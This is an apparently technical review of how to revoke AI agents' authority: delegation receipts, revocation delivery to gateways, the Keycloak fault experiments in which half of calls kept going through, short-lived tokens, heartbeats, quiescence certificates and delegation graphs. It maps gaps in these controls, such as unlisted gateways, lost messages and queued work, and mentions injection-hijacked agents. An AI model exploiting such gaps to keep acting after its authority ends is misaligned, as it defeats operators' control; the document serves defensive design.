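A revocation may reach the gateway during an agent's action. The draft lets the action finish only if it is non-destructive and idempotent, meaning doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Reading a file is the standard example. The gateway must abort any other action immediately, then block everything that follows and end the session.

If the user revokes the receipt while the agent is reading her calendar, the read finishes. If the agent is deleting old appointments, the deletion stops, and some may already be gone. The draft doesn't require the agent to restore them or report how far it got. It also doesn't cover an action that has left the operator's control, such as a payment the bank has already received.

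Treating reads as harmless is a mistake when authority is revoked because of theft. The Drift attackers copied customer records with read-only queries, and this rule would have let a running query finish. The revocation entry already includes a reason, so the gateway could also stop reads when that reason is a stolen key or a hijacked agent.

### What the tests cover

Authproof's software is an early prototype that passes 1,305 of the company's own tests, which cover the 15 checks, the session scores, the two CAEP events and the revocation log. Such tests can show that the code does what its developers intended, but they are little evidence that the default scores are sensible. Software that waits until the 113th injection to act would still pass if its developers designed it that way.

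The prototype only simulates the enclave protection, using a software stand-in for hardware attestation, and doesn't meet the draft's own requirements for full compliance. The list of completed features doesn't include the operating-system filter, although Nelson considers it necessary to stop a compromised agent from bypassing the checks.

The draft reports no trials against known attacks, such as those that Suresh and Gao ran on AgentCap. Its most important missing figure is how reliably the software detects an injection, because both the session scores and the action score depend on it. The draft also gives no measurements of how long a revocation takes to reach a gateway; the 60 and 300 seconds are recommendations.

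The published procedure is also ambiguous about whether an agent can use its receipt twice. In one description, the replay check refuses a receipt only when another check of the same receipt is in progress. In the step-by-step version, it refuses any receipt the gateway has already seen in the session, so the agent's second action would fail. The prototype's developers must have chosen a workable reading, but an independent team working from the text could choose the other. A second implementation would be a good way to find such problems before anyone relies on the protocol.

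## Whether a revocation takes effect: the Keycloak gateway experiments

After an issuer records a revocation, the notice may have to pass through several other systems before a gateway blocks the agent. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) deliberately broke the last link in such a chain. Every delivery report still showed success, but half of the gateways kept accepting the agent's calls.

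### Six stages from record to effect

Liu and colleagues divide a revocation into six stages. In their set-up, a login system notifies receivers of the revocation, and each receiver notifies several gateways.

| Stage | What has happened | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation | Issuer |
| C1 | The sending system has queued a signed message | Sending system |
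| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged the message | Sending system |
| C3 | The receiver has checked and stored the message | Receiver |
| C4 | Every gateway has blocked the token and sent back a receipt | Gateways |
| C5 | No call through these gateways has had an effect during a set period | A separate check of the files and databases |

They count a revocation as complete under this condition:

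complete = C0 and (C4 and C5 at every gateway)

The condition omits the middle stages because it doesn't matter how news of the revocation reached the gateway. C5 needs separate evidence because a faulty gateway could send a receipt and still let calls through.

The verdict covers only the gateways, calls and period that somebody listed in advance, and that person may forget a gateway. For example, Salesloft's first notice about Drift concerned only the Salesforce connections, so a list drawn up that day would have left out the Google mailboxes.

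### Why delivery reports can't prove completion

Liu and colleagues prove that evidence from stages C0 to C3 cannot establish whether a revocation is complete. Their proof compares two cases in which the issuer records the same revocation and the receiver acknowledges and stores the same message. In the first, every gateway then blocks the token. In the second, the link from the receiver to one gateway fails, and a call through that gateway succeeds.

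An observer who sees only the first four stages has the same evidence in both cases and so must give the same answer. "Complete" is correct only in the first case, so either answer will be wrong in one of them.

The proof applies to any delivery system whose last link can fail unnoticed. It no longer holds if messages are certain to reach the gateways within a known time, which few networks can guarantee, or if a gateway stops accepting calls when it receives no messages. The second option is practical, but it makes the agent less reliable.

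Existing confirmations mostly cover the early stages. The success code in the OAuth revocation standard comes from the issuer. Parecki's Global Token Revocation has an optional completion message, but as Liu and colleagues point out, this message concerns the issuer's own tokens and requires no receipts from gateways. *Agent Control Delivery Evidence* (2026), an individual draft submitted to the IETF, also separates receipt, enforcement and observed effect. It covers how to reconcile missing or conflicting evidence and leaves the receipt format to others.

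### One broken link, with delivery reported as successful

The main experiment used 16 rented servers. Eight were gateways, and the others included two receivers, a file service, a database service and Keycloak, an open-source login system. Receiver A served gateways 1 to 4 and receiver B served gateways 5 to 8. The gateways guarded 225 test calls, of which 112 created a file and 113 added a database row.

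Each round had three phases:

1. **Normal delivery.** A user session ended with a real logout, and Keycloak sent both receivers a signed CAEP event reporting it. The team waited until the gateways had blocked the token, then sent all 225 calls.
2. **Fault.** A firewall rule stopped receiver B from passing the event to its gateways. Everything else kept working, including the link from Keycloak to receiver B and the links from the gateways to the tools.
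3. **Recovery.** The team removed the rule, waited for the missing receipts and sent the calls again.

Half of the rounds began with the fault instead of normal delivery. The team counted the effects by inspecting the files and database rows rather than relying on the gateways' responses. The table gives the totals for 30 rounds.

| Phase | Calls sent | Calls carried out | What receiver B had |
|---|---|---|---|
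| Normal delivery | 6,750 | 0 | Event stored, four gateway receipts |
| Fault | 6,750 | 3,360 | Event stored, no gateway receipts |
| Recovery | 6,750 | 0 | Event stored, four gateway receipts |

In every round with the fault, the gateways carried out 112 of 225 calls (49.78%). Each time, Receiver B had sent Keycloak a response accepting the event. The team then rebuilt the whole system on separate servers and got the same counts.

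The layout fixed this percentage in advance. Receiver B's four gateways handled 112 of the 225 calls, so cutting them off let exactly those calls through. If receiver B had served only two gateways, the share would have been about 25%. The experiment therefore doesn't estimate how often revocations fail in real systems, even after 60 repetitions, but the second deployment shows that the result didn't depend on an accident in the first.

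The zero for normal delivery also excludes any calls an agent could make while the revocation event was still on its way, because the team sent the calls only after the gateways had blocked the token. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how long the exposure window lasts.

Keycloak did not cause the failure, because its role ended when the receiver accepted the event. The team had written the receivers, the gateways and the software that matched a user session to an agent's token. To check that its own gateway code hadn't caused the result, the team repeated the test on one machine with Open Policy Agent (OPA), a widely used program for deciding which requests to allow. This time the fault cut off updates to the part of the system that guarded files. During the fault, all 112 file calls went through and OPA blocked all 113 database calls. After recovery, OPA blocked all 225 calls.

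### A live agent after the logout

The calls in these tests came from a fixed list, but a real agent reacts when a gateway refuses a call. Liu and colleagues therefore ran an agent from MCPMark, a public set of tasks that require tools, on ten file and database tasks. The agent used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model released in April 2025, about 18 months before the paper.

The team logged the user out after the agent's first tool call had finished but before the agent saw the result. The agent could then retry, choose another tool or stop. Each task ran twice under each condition.

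| | Normal delivery | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 20 | 20 |
| Runs with calls after the logout | 17 | 18 |
| Calls after the logout | 31 | 344 |
| Calls the gateway allowed | 0 | 344 |
| Changes to files or databases | 0 | 145 |

When the gateway refused its calls, the agent gave up after about two attempts. Under the fault, it made about 19 further calls per run because it received no signal to stop. So the difference between 31 and 344 reflects both what the fault let through and how this agent responds to refusals.

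The agent completed the task correctly in only 4 of the 60 runs, 20 of which had no revocation. A newer model might make fewer useless calls and more effective ones, so the count of 145 changes is specific to this agent. The refusal results probably apply more widely, because a gateway that has blocked a token refuses it whichever model is calling.

The six-stage test counted only changes as effects, so an operator who uses it after a theft like the one at Drift should also count completed reads.

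### How often weaker tests wrongly report completion

Liu and colleagues also wrote a program, the monitor, that collects the evidence and determines whether a revocation is complete. It can report that the revocation is complete, that some gateways haven't confirmed it, that evidence about effects is missing, or that a call went through. A late receipt doesn't erase a call that has already gone through.

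The experiments compared three rules on eight prepared cases, only one of which met the paper's definition of completion. The rule that accepts the receiver's stored event (C3) marked all eight complete, so seven were false completions. The rule that waits for every gateway's receipt (C4) produced five false completions, and the monitor produced none.

The monitor's perfect score is weak evidence for the definition, because the correct answers came from the same definition. It mainly shows that the program works as written. In three of the C4 rule's five errors, a call had an effect despite the receipts. In the other two, the observation period was still open or evidence was missing, so the revocation might have worked but lacked proof. For a low-risk tool, it would often be reasonable to wait for gateway receipts and accept that uncertainty.

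The monitor runs quickly in a small system. With eight gateways and 225 calls, nearly all verdicts took under 1.4 milliseconds. Recording evidence is slower. Storing 10,000 call results one by one took about ten seconds.

### Two hypotheses that failed

The team had also hoped to show that a better delivery method could close the gap cheaply. It simulated ten methods on 1,000 gateways and set limits in advance on cost, lost availability and missing evidence. The most promising method sent each revocation directly, then used a second, independent route to deliver any that were missed. In the main alternative, each gateway read a signed log every ten seconds.

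| Share of direct messages blocked | Method | Calls accepted after revocation, per gateway | Messages per gateway | Within the limit of 8.1 messages? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Direct delivery with repair | 0.9 | 8.0 | Yes |
| 20% | Reading the log | 50.5 | 6.0 | Yes |
| 50% | Direct delivery with repair | 1.7 | 9.5 | No |
| 50% | Reading the log | 50.5 | 6.0 | Yes |

At 50% the repair method exceeded the message limit, so the hypothesis failed. Liu and colleagues were right to report this, but the failure reflects the choice of limit more than the quality of the method. Repair prevented about 49 unauthorised calls for 3.5 extra messages per gateway, which a company whose agents move money would gladly accept.

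The second hypothesis was that a scheduling method that accounted for risk would reduce harm by at least 30% compared with treating everything equally. On 204 recorded runs of MCPMark tasks, the method did slightly worse on both measures, with margins of error too wide to show a real difference. These results don't support ranking gateways by risk when sending out revocations.

### Short-lived tokens or pushed revocation

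The simplest way to cope with lost revocation messages is to avoid depending on them. Prakash's AIP does this by using tokens that expire in under an hour. Its gateways don't wait for revocation messages, so the broken link in the Keycloak experiment would not have affected them. But an agent making 20 calls a minute could make up to 1,200 more calls in that hour, and Prakash acknowledges that the token alone doesn't stop a thief from reusing a copy before it expires.

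Speed makes this worse. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, calculates the greatest number of unauthorised calls as follows, where v is the agent's calls per second:

- Short-lived tokens: v × token lifetime
- Pushed revocation: v × delivery time
- Tokens limited to n calls: n

At 100 calls a second, a 60-second token allows 6,000 calls, a revocation push that takes five seconds allows 500, and a 50-call limit allows 50. Parakhin's simulation gave exactly these numbers in every run, which confirms the arithmetic but shows little beyond it. The call limit is attractive for fast agents, but it also needs an expiry time, because an agent that makes one call a day could otherwise keep a 50-call token for seven weeks.

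The formula for pushed revocation assumes that the message arrives. If messages can get lost, the comparison depends on how often that happens. The table gives the average number of calls an agent makes after the revocation if it makes 20 calls a minute, a push takes five seconds, and the revocation comes at a random point in the token's life.

| Share of gateways the push never reaches | 60-minute tokens with push | 5-minute tokens without push | 5-minute tokens with push |
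|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 50 | 2 |
| 8% | 50 | 50 | 6 |
| 20% | 121 | 50 | 11 |

Pushing revocations to the gateways works better than shortening the token lifetime, as long as the push misses fewer than about 8% of gateways. Nobody has published the share that pushes miss in practice. The averages also don't show the worst case, in which an agent with an hour-long token can make 1,200 calls through a gateway that the push missed. Using both methods is safest, because a short token lifetime limits the damage when a push fails.

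Short token lifetimes make agents more dependent on the issuer. Suppose the issuer is down for ten minutes and agents renew their tokens only when they expire. With five-minute tokens, every agent stops, for 7.5 minutes on average, while with 60-minute tokens only one in six stops, for about five minutes. If a person must approve each renewal, short lifetimes also mean more requests, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that people may respond by granting broad approvals that are remembered for later requests. Routine renewals should therefore be automatic, and the issuer should refuse them once it has recorded a revocation.

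### Refusing when the news is stale

Receiver B's gateways could not detect a fault from the lack of revocations, because on most days none arrive. If a signal is sent regularly, its absence shows that something is wrong.

Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, applies the idea to agents that start other agents. The parent agent signs a short message, called a heartbeat, every ten seconds. Each sub-agent must attach a recent heartbeat when it identifies itself to a gateway, and the gateway checks its age against its own clock. When the operator shuts the parent down, the heartbeats stop and the sub-agents lose access within this time:

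longest delay = maximum heartbeat age + heartbeat interval + clock error

With the recommended settings, that comes to about 40 seconds, or 13 calls at 20 a minute. Deochake reports a 90-fold improvement over a token that lasts an hour. Over a five-minute token, the improvement is 7.5-fold. In tests with live agents, revoking the parent cut off a group of 49 agents on four levels within the calculated time.

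The heartbeat travels with the agent's own call, so a broken link between receiver and gateway wouldn't keep the token usable. Someone still has to stop the parent, because the heartbeats continue if the principal logs out and the parent's operator is never told. An attacker who steals the parent's heartbeat key can also keep producing heartbeats, so Deochake wants that key in an enclave.

The drawback is lost availability, because a gateway can't distinguish a dead parent from a broken connection. Deochake reports that spare heartbeats, grace periods and several delivery routes reduce wrongful refusals to 0.01% even when the network loses many messages. That figure applies only to scattered losses. If the connection fails completely for two minutes, every sub-agent stops after roughly 40 seconds unless the operator allows a longer grace period, and any time added to the grace period also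 adds to the exposure window.

### Sending the revocation again

Resending an event doesn't reduce availability, but the sender has to know that it needs to resend. In the Keycloak experiment the receiver had accepted the event, so Keycloak marked it as delivered and had nothing left to resend. The team confirmed that receivers can also collect events from Keycloak themselves, but a receiver won't find an event there that it has already acknowledged. A missing receipt from the gateway therefore has to trigger the resend.

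The repair also has to take a different route from the original message. *Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* (Singla, 2026), an IETF draft unrelated to Prakash's protocol of the same name, includes optional push notices of revocation. Liu and colleagues modelled these notices with retries after one, two and four seconds. When 20% of the direct messages were blocked, the notices reached only 80% of the gateways, because the retries used the same blocked routes. Direct delivery with an independent repair route reached all the gateways.

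Even repeated delivery can't help a gateway that is cut off completely. The gateway keeps accepting the revoked token until the token expires or the connection returns, so repeated delivery should always be combined with a limited token lifetime.

### Checking at every call

Subramanian and Sengupta generally prefer a live query to the issuer before each call. This query doesn't depend on a message arriving in advance, but it's difficult to decide what to do when the issuer doesn't respond.

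When a gateway's revocation query goes unanswered, letting the call through keeps the agent working but also allows an attacker who can block the query to keep using a revoked token. Refusing the call prevents this but also stops honest agents. In the model by Liu and colleagues, refusing stopped 20% of legitimate calls when a fifth of the connections were blocked. Checking each call also took 600 messages per gateway, compared with eight for direct delivery with repair.

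| Remedy | Longest delay after revocation | Lost availability |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens under one hour | Up to 60 minutes | Agents stop if they can't renew |
| Five-minute tokens | 5 minutes | The same, but sooner in an outage |
| Refusing without a recent heartbeat | About 40 seconds | Agents stop when heartbeats don't arrive |
| Repeated delivery by a second route | Usually seconds, but until expiry if the gateway stays cut off | None |
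| Check at every call, refusing if there is no answer | None for new calls | All calls fail while the issuer is out of reach |

Singla's draft combines these methods according to risk. For low-risk actions, the gateway uses a list of revoked agents that the registry must update every 15 minutes, so a revoked agent making 20 calls a minute could make up to 300 before the next update. For sensitive actions, the gateway must check the agent's status live and refuse the request if it gets no answer. The rule depends on the riskiest permission requested, and operators may not choose the looser one just because it is faster. This seems sensible, since it lets a search agent keep working through a short outage but holds payments until the gateway can check for revocation.

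Fifteen minutes is still long for an agent that reads customer records, and the six-stage test suggests a way to shorten it. If a gateway hasn't confirmed a revocation within, say, ten seconds, the system can send the revocation by another route and instruct the tools behind that gateway to reject the agent's calls themselves. This affects only calls through that gateway, and the other agents keep working.

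## Work already under way when authority ends

A gateway that blocks an agent's next call can't take back the calls it has already let through. Work those calls started may be waiting in a queue, running on another company's server or holding a reservation that another program can still confirm. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes a way to establish when such work can no longer have any new effect.

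### A stopped agent that still books a hall

Their counterexample involves a worker program that two principals share. Suppose a company's marketing and sales departments both use the same booking agent. Marketing also has a planning agent, which asks a hotel to hold a conference hall for $8,000 and puts a message in the booking agent's queue to confirm it. At 10:00 marketing calls off the conference:

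1. The service running the task acknowledges the cancellation.
2. The issuer revokes the planning agent's token.
3. The planning agent's process exits.
4. At 10:03 the booking agent reads the message in its queue and confirms the hall. The hotel charges $8,000.

At 10:01 everything marketing could see indicated that the work had stopped. Each observation was correct but covered only part of the system.

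| What marketing sees | What it establishes | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| The service acknowledges the cancellation | The service received the request | The work continues |
| The issuer revokes the token | That token is no longer valid at the issuer | A service acts on a request it accepted earlier |
| The process exits | One program has ended | Queues, timers and other agents carry on |

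Acknowledgement of a cancellation is the weakest evidence that work has stopped. The Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* extension, a draft for long-running tool calls, requires a server to acknowledge a cancellation but not to stop the work, so the task may still finish normally. The agent's software may delete its record of the task as soon as it sends the cancellation, so the principal may never learn that the task finished.

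*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, July 2026) found that stop and approval functions in widely used agent frameworks did not reliably halt pending actions.

The six-stage test from the Keycloak experiments could miss this kind of work too. It checks for effects only during a set period, and a service may already have accepted a job that it will run next week.

### Closing off the old authority

Zhu and Wang call their goal "root-scoped authorization quiescence". The root is the original grant of authority, here marketing's, and quiescence means that nothing new can take effect under it. Programs may keep running for other principals. The protocol works as follows:

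1. **Retire the old authority.** A central ledger gives each grant a version number. When marketing withdraws, the ledger retires version 1, and from then on the issuer can't create, pass on or widen any authority under it. In the same step the ledger freezes a list of every service and queue that marketing's work can reach, and a list of the messages already sent between them.
2. **Find the work that depends on it.** Every task, timer, reservation and derived token has a record of the authority it runs under.
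3. **Block it wherever effects occur.** Each service that can produce an effect, such as the hotel's booking system, adds a fence to its own log. After that point it rejects every request made under version 1.
4. **Account for queued and transferred work.** Each message between services has a tracking number and needs exactly one recorded ending. Either a known task accepted the message, a fence rejected it, or it expired.
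5. **Issue a certificate.** Each service signs a report on its own part. A verifier combines the reports and signs a certificate only if nothing is missing or still open.

Retiring the authority doesn't by itself stop the hotel. Suppose the ledger retires version 1 at 10:00:00 and the hotel adds its fence at 10:00:20. A confirmation that reaches the hotel at 10:00:12 still goes through, while one that arrives at 10:00:25 fails. The hotel has to issue a receipt for the earlier one, and its log must show this order:

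accepted request → fence → receipt

The hotel uses its own log to decide which request came first, so its clock doesn't have to agree with the ledger's. The 20 seconds before the fence are still part of the exposure window, and an agent making 20 calls a minute could make six or seven calls in that time, which the certificate accounts for but doesn't prevent.

The service has to check an agent's authority again when it makes a change permanent, because notifying the agent isn't enough. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, found that notices helped agents follow the rules, but authority can end after an agent last checked.

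The tracking numbers deal with messages in transit. Suppose the planning agent's server has sent its message and has nothing left to do, while the booking agent's server hasn't received it and has an empty queue. Both servers can truthfully report that they have no open work, yet the message can still confirm the hall. The verifier therefore requires that:

messages on the frozen list = messages sent = messages with a recorded ending

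It compares the individual tracking numbers. Comparing totals would not be enough, because one lost message and one duplicate would cancel out.

### Three verdicts

| Verdict | When the verifier returns it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quiescent | Every fence is in place and all work is accounted for | The hotel's fence rejected the confirmation, and nothing else is open |
| Not quiescent | There is sound evidence of work that is still open | The confirmation is still in the queue |
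| Indeterminate | Evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory | The hotel doesn't respond |

A known problem takes priority over missing evidence. If the message is still in the queue and the hotel doesn't respond, the verdict is "not quiescent".

Missing evidence can't count as success, for much the same reason that delivery reports couldn't prove completion in the Keycloak experiments. If the hotel offers no way to list or block pending confirmations, marketing has the same evidence whether no confirmation is pending or one will take effect in an hour. Reporting the result as "indeterminate" avoids false assurance and shows the operator where evidence is missing.

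Waiting longer doesn't solve this, because even an hour of silence is consistent with both cases. The protocol therefore never treats a missing answer as success, even after a timeout, failed retries or an assurance from the agent.

The drawback is that a single uncooperative service can delay the certificate forever. Zhu and Wang prove that a certificate will eventually arrive only if, among other conditions, every required service recovers and installs its fence, and every message reaches a recorded ending. Services that agents use today may not support this. Zhou and Zhang write that some services can cancel a submitted request, while others can only prevent duplicates or report whether the request completed. They suggest basing recovery rules on what each service can do. For example, a status report could settle an indeterminate verdict about one request, but protection against duplicates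 would not stop the original request from going through.

If the hotel can't block the confirmation, the operator may be able to block the payment. The company's bank could refuse the $8,000 charge, although marketing might still have a booked hall and owe the hotel a cancellation fee. A certificate based on the bank's fence should therefore cover only the payment.

### Work that a second principal also authorised

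Suppose marketing and sales planned the conference together, and either department could book the hall on its own. If marketing withdraws, sales may still want the booking. But if company policy required both departments to approve the booking, marketing's withdrawal should end it.

Zhu and Wang record every combination of grants that is sufficient for a task:

- {marketing}, {sales}: either department's authority is enough.
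- {marketing, sales}: the task needs both.

Even in the first case, the booking doesn't continue automatically. The confirmation was running under marketing's authority, so the system has to switch it to sales' authority in a single step. It checks that sales' grant is still current and sufficient on its own, and that the remaining action hasn't changed, so the switch can't be used to book a larger hall, for example. The switch doesn't apply to sub-agents unless the same step covers them. Without these rules, the booking agent could go on using marketing's authority because it also works for sales.

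The protocol doesn't specifically require anyone to ask sales. Sales had authority to spend the full $8,000, but if the departments had agreed to share the cost, it could end up paying more than it agreed to. An operator should ask for re-authorisation when one principal's withdrawal leaves the other with a larger bill.

Revoking everything below marketing's token would be simpler, but it would also stop the booking agent's work for sales. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose a more precise calculation for a withdrawn delegation:

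agents to revoke = agents with authority before the withdrawal − agents with authority after it

An agent has authority as long as at least one unbroken chain of valid delegations connects it to a principal. If the booking agent delegates to a payment agent and marketing then withdraws, both agents still have authority through sales. VERA therefore revokes neither, whereas a full cascade would revoke both.

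A cascade can also revoke too little if it stops at a company's boundary. Suppose only marketing uses the booking agent, and the payment agent belongs to another firm. The company's system would revoke the booking agent's authority but not the payment agent's, even though the payment agent has no other source of authority.

Liu, Yu and Jiang replayed 1,960 withdrawals on recorded runs of agent workflows. A full cascade, which revokes everything below the withdrawn delegation, stopped exactly the right agents in 35.7% of cases, and a cascade limited to one organisation did so in 49.0%. In 320 selected cases where a shared agent still had authority from elsewhere, the full cascade revoked it every time and VERA never did.

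VERA gets a perfect score because the test uses VERA's own formula to define the right answer. The researchers also designed the workflows, so the percentages don't show how much disruption a cascade would cause in practice. They found steps with more than one source in 31 of 47 workflow graphs from public software. Those graphs show the order programs run in, which isn't necessarily how authority passes between agents, but they suggest that sharing is not rare.

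When several departments withdraw authority at once, the system has to remove all the withdrawn grants before calculating what remains. If marketing and sales both withdraw and the system calculates each withdrawal separately from the original records, it will keep the booking agent both times, because each calculation still counts the other department's grant. On randomly generated graphs, combining separate calculations missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases. An operator could easily make this mistake after an attack, when many delegations have to end at once.

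VERA determines which agents lose authority but not what happens to work they have already started. In the hotel example, VERA would correctly let the booking agent keep working for sales, but it would not find the confirmation that marketing's agent had left in the queue. Liu and colleagues also leave the delivery of revocations to other systems. An operator could use VERA to decide which agents to stop and Zhu and Wang's protocol to close off their unfinished work. The operator would have to change VERA's rule for tasks that need two approvals, because VERA assumes that any one surviving chain is enough.

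### What the tests cover

Zhu and Wang tested their protocol in 17 cases on a local ledger. The "effects" were harmless records, and the tests involved no outside service. In the main comparison, a separate worker process had scheduled an effect before the test program intervened.

| Intervention | Cases | Late effects accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 | 2 |
| Retiring the old authority, without a fence | 1 | 1 |
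| Retiring the authority and adding a fence | 2 | 0 |
| The same, followed by a restart or an attempt by a process with outdated records | 2 | 0 |

The difference between the second and third rows shows that the fence is what stops an effect already on its way. The other ten cases covered problems such as missing evidence, messages in transit and a switch to a second principal. All 17 cases ended as expected.

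Zhu and Wang also wrote a separate checker, which confirmed the results in all 17 cases. They then altered the recorded traces in 44 ways, recalculating the hashes each time so that the checker couldn't detect an alteration from a mismatched hash alone. It had to detect impossible events, such as a message sent after the ledger had frozen its list, and it rejected all 44 altered traces.

These results are good evidence that the program follows its design. They provide little evidence of how it would work with a real hotel or bank, because Zhu and Wang chose the cases, expected outcomes and alterations themselves. The tests also don't show how long it would take to close off an agent's work across several companies.

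The proof behind the broader safety claim assumes that every effect passes through a service on the frozen list. As in the six-stage test, somebody may forget to list a service. If the agent holds an API key for that service, the verifier could issue the certificate while the agent can still use the key.

The protocol doesn't reverse completed effects either. If the hotel accepted the confirmation before its fence, marketing still has the hall. Cancelling the booking is a new action, which the planning agent no longer has authority to take. Zhu and Wang leave such clean-up to a separately authorised process. The issuer could, for example, create a short-lived token that permits only the cancellation of this booking. If the planning agent may have been hijacked, the token should go to a different agent or a person.

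### Whether to finish or abort the work

Zhu and Wang apply the same procedure whatever the reason for ending the authority. The reason still matters to an operator deciding what to do with requests that a service has accepted but not completed.

Reaching a spending limit is usually no reason to abort a payment already in progress. If the gateway reserved the money while the agent was within its budget, the payment can settle. Aborting it could leave a traveller with a flight but no hotel, even though the principal had allowed enough money for both.

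*AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) uses a similar boundary for revocation. For services that can safely recognise a repeated request, it stores the request before sending it. A revocation blocks the request if it arrives before the request is stored. A later revocation doesn't recall it, and the amount stays reserved until the outcome is known. In 30 trials with the payment company Stripe, overlapping a confirmation with a cancellation never produced a duplicate effect. The trials support AID-Guard's handling of uncertain outcomes, but not a general rule that every submitted payment should settle.

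After an enclave integrity failure, pending requests may have come from an attacker. Suppose a payroll server passes its attestation check at 10:00 and fails the next one at 10:05. An attacker may have created any payment the server queued between the checks, even one within the agent's scope and budget. The operator should cancel those payments wherever the bank still allows it. Payments queued before 10:00 are less suspect but still worth reviewing.

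The operator also can't rely on the suspect server to report what remains in its queue. Zhu and Wang's proof no longer holds if an attacker controls the host's operating system or the software that reports on its work. The fence should therefore be at the bank, and the verifier should treat the server's report as missing evidence.

Sales may still have authority, as a second principal, to run its work, but it can't do so safely on a compromised machine. The operator should move that work to an uncompromised machine and check any requests the old machine had prepared before switching them to sales' authority.

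Aborting can also do harm. If the server has paid 120 of 200 salaries, stopping leaves 80 employees unpaid. Receipts from the bank would let the operator see who has been paid and pay the rest from an uncompromised machine, without paying anyone twice. If the attestation has merely expired, the bank can hold the remaining payments until the server attests again.

After a scope breach, the gateway has already refused the offending call, so earlier permitted work can normally finish. If the call suggests that an attacker has hijacked the agent, the operator should hold everything the agent has queued since it read the document suspected of carrying the attack, even requests within scope.

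When a principal signal ends an agent's authority, what happens to unfinished work depends on what the person has withdrawn. If a customer no longer wants a trip, the operator should stop any bookings that the airline or hotel hasn't yet accepted and try to cancel those it has. If an employee leaves, the company can authorize the supplier payments her agent has queued itself.

The type of action alone is a poor basis for these decisions. For example, the Delegation Receipt Protocol's rule for actions in progress would have a gateway abort even a payment within budget.
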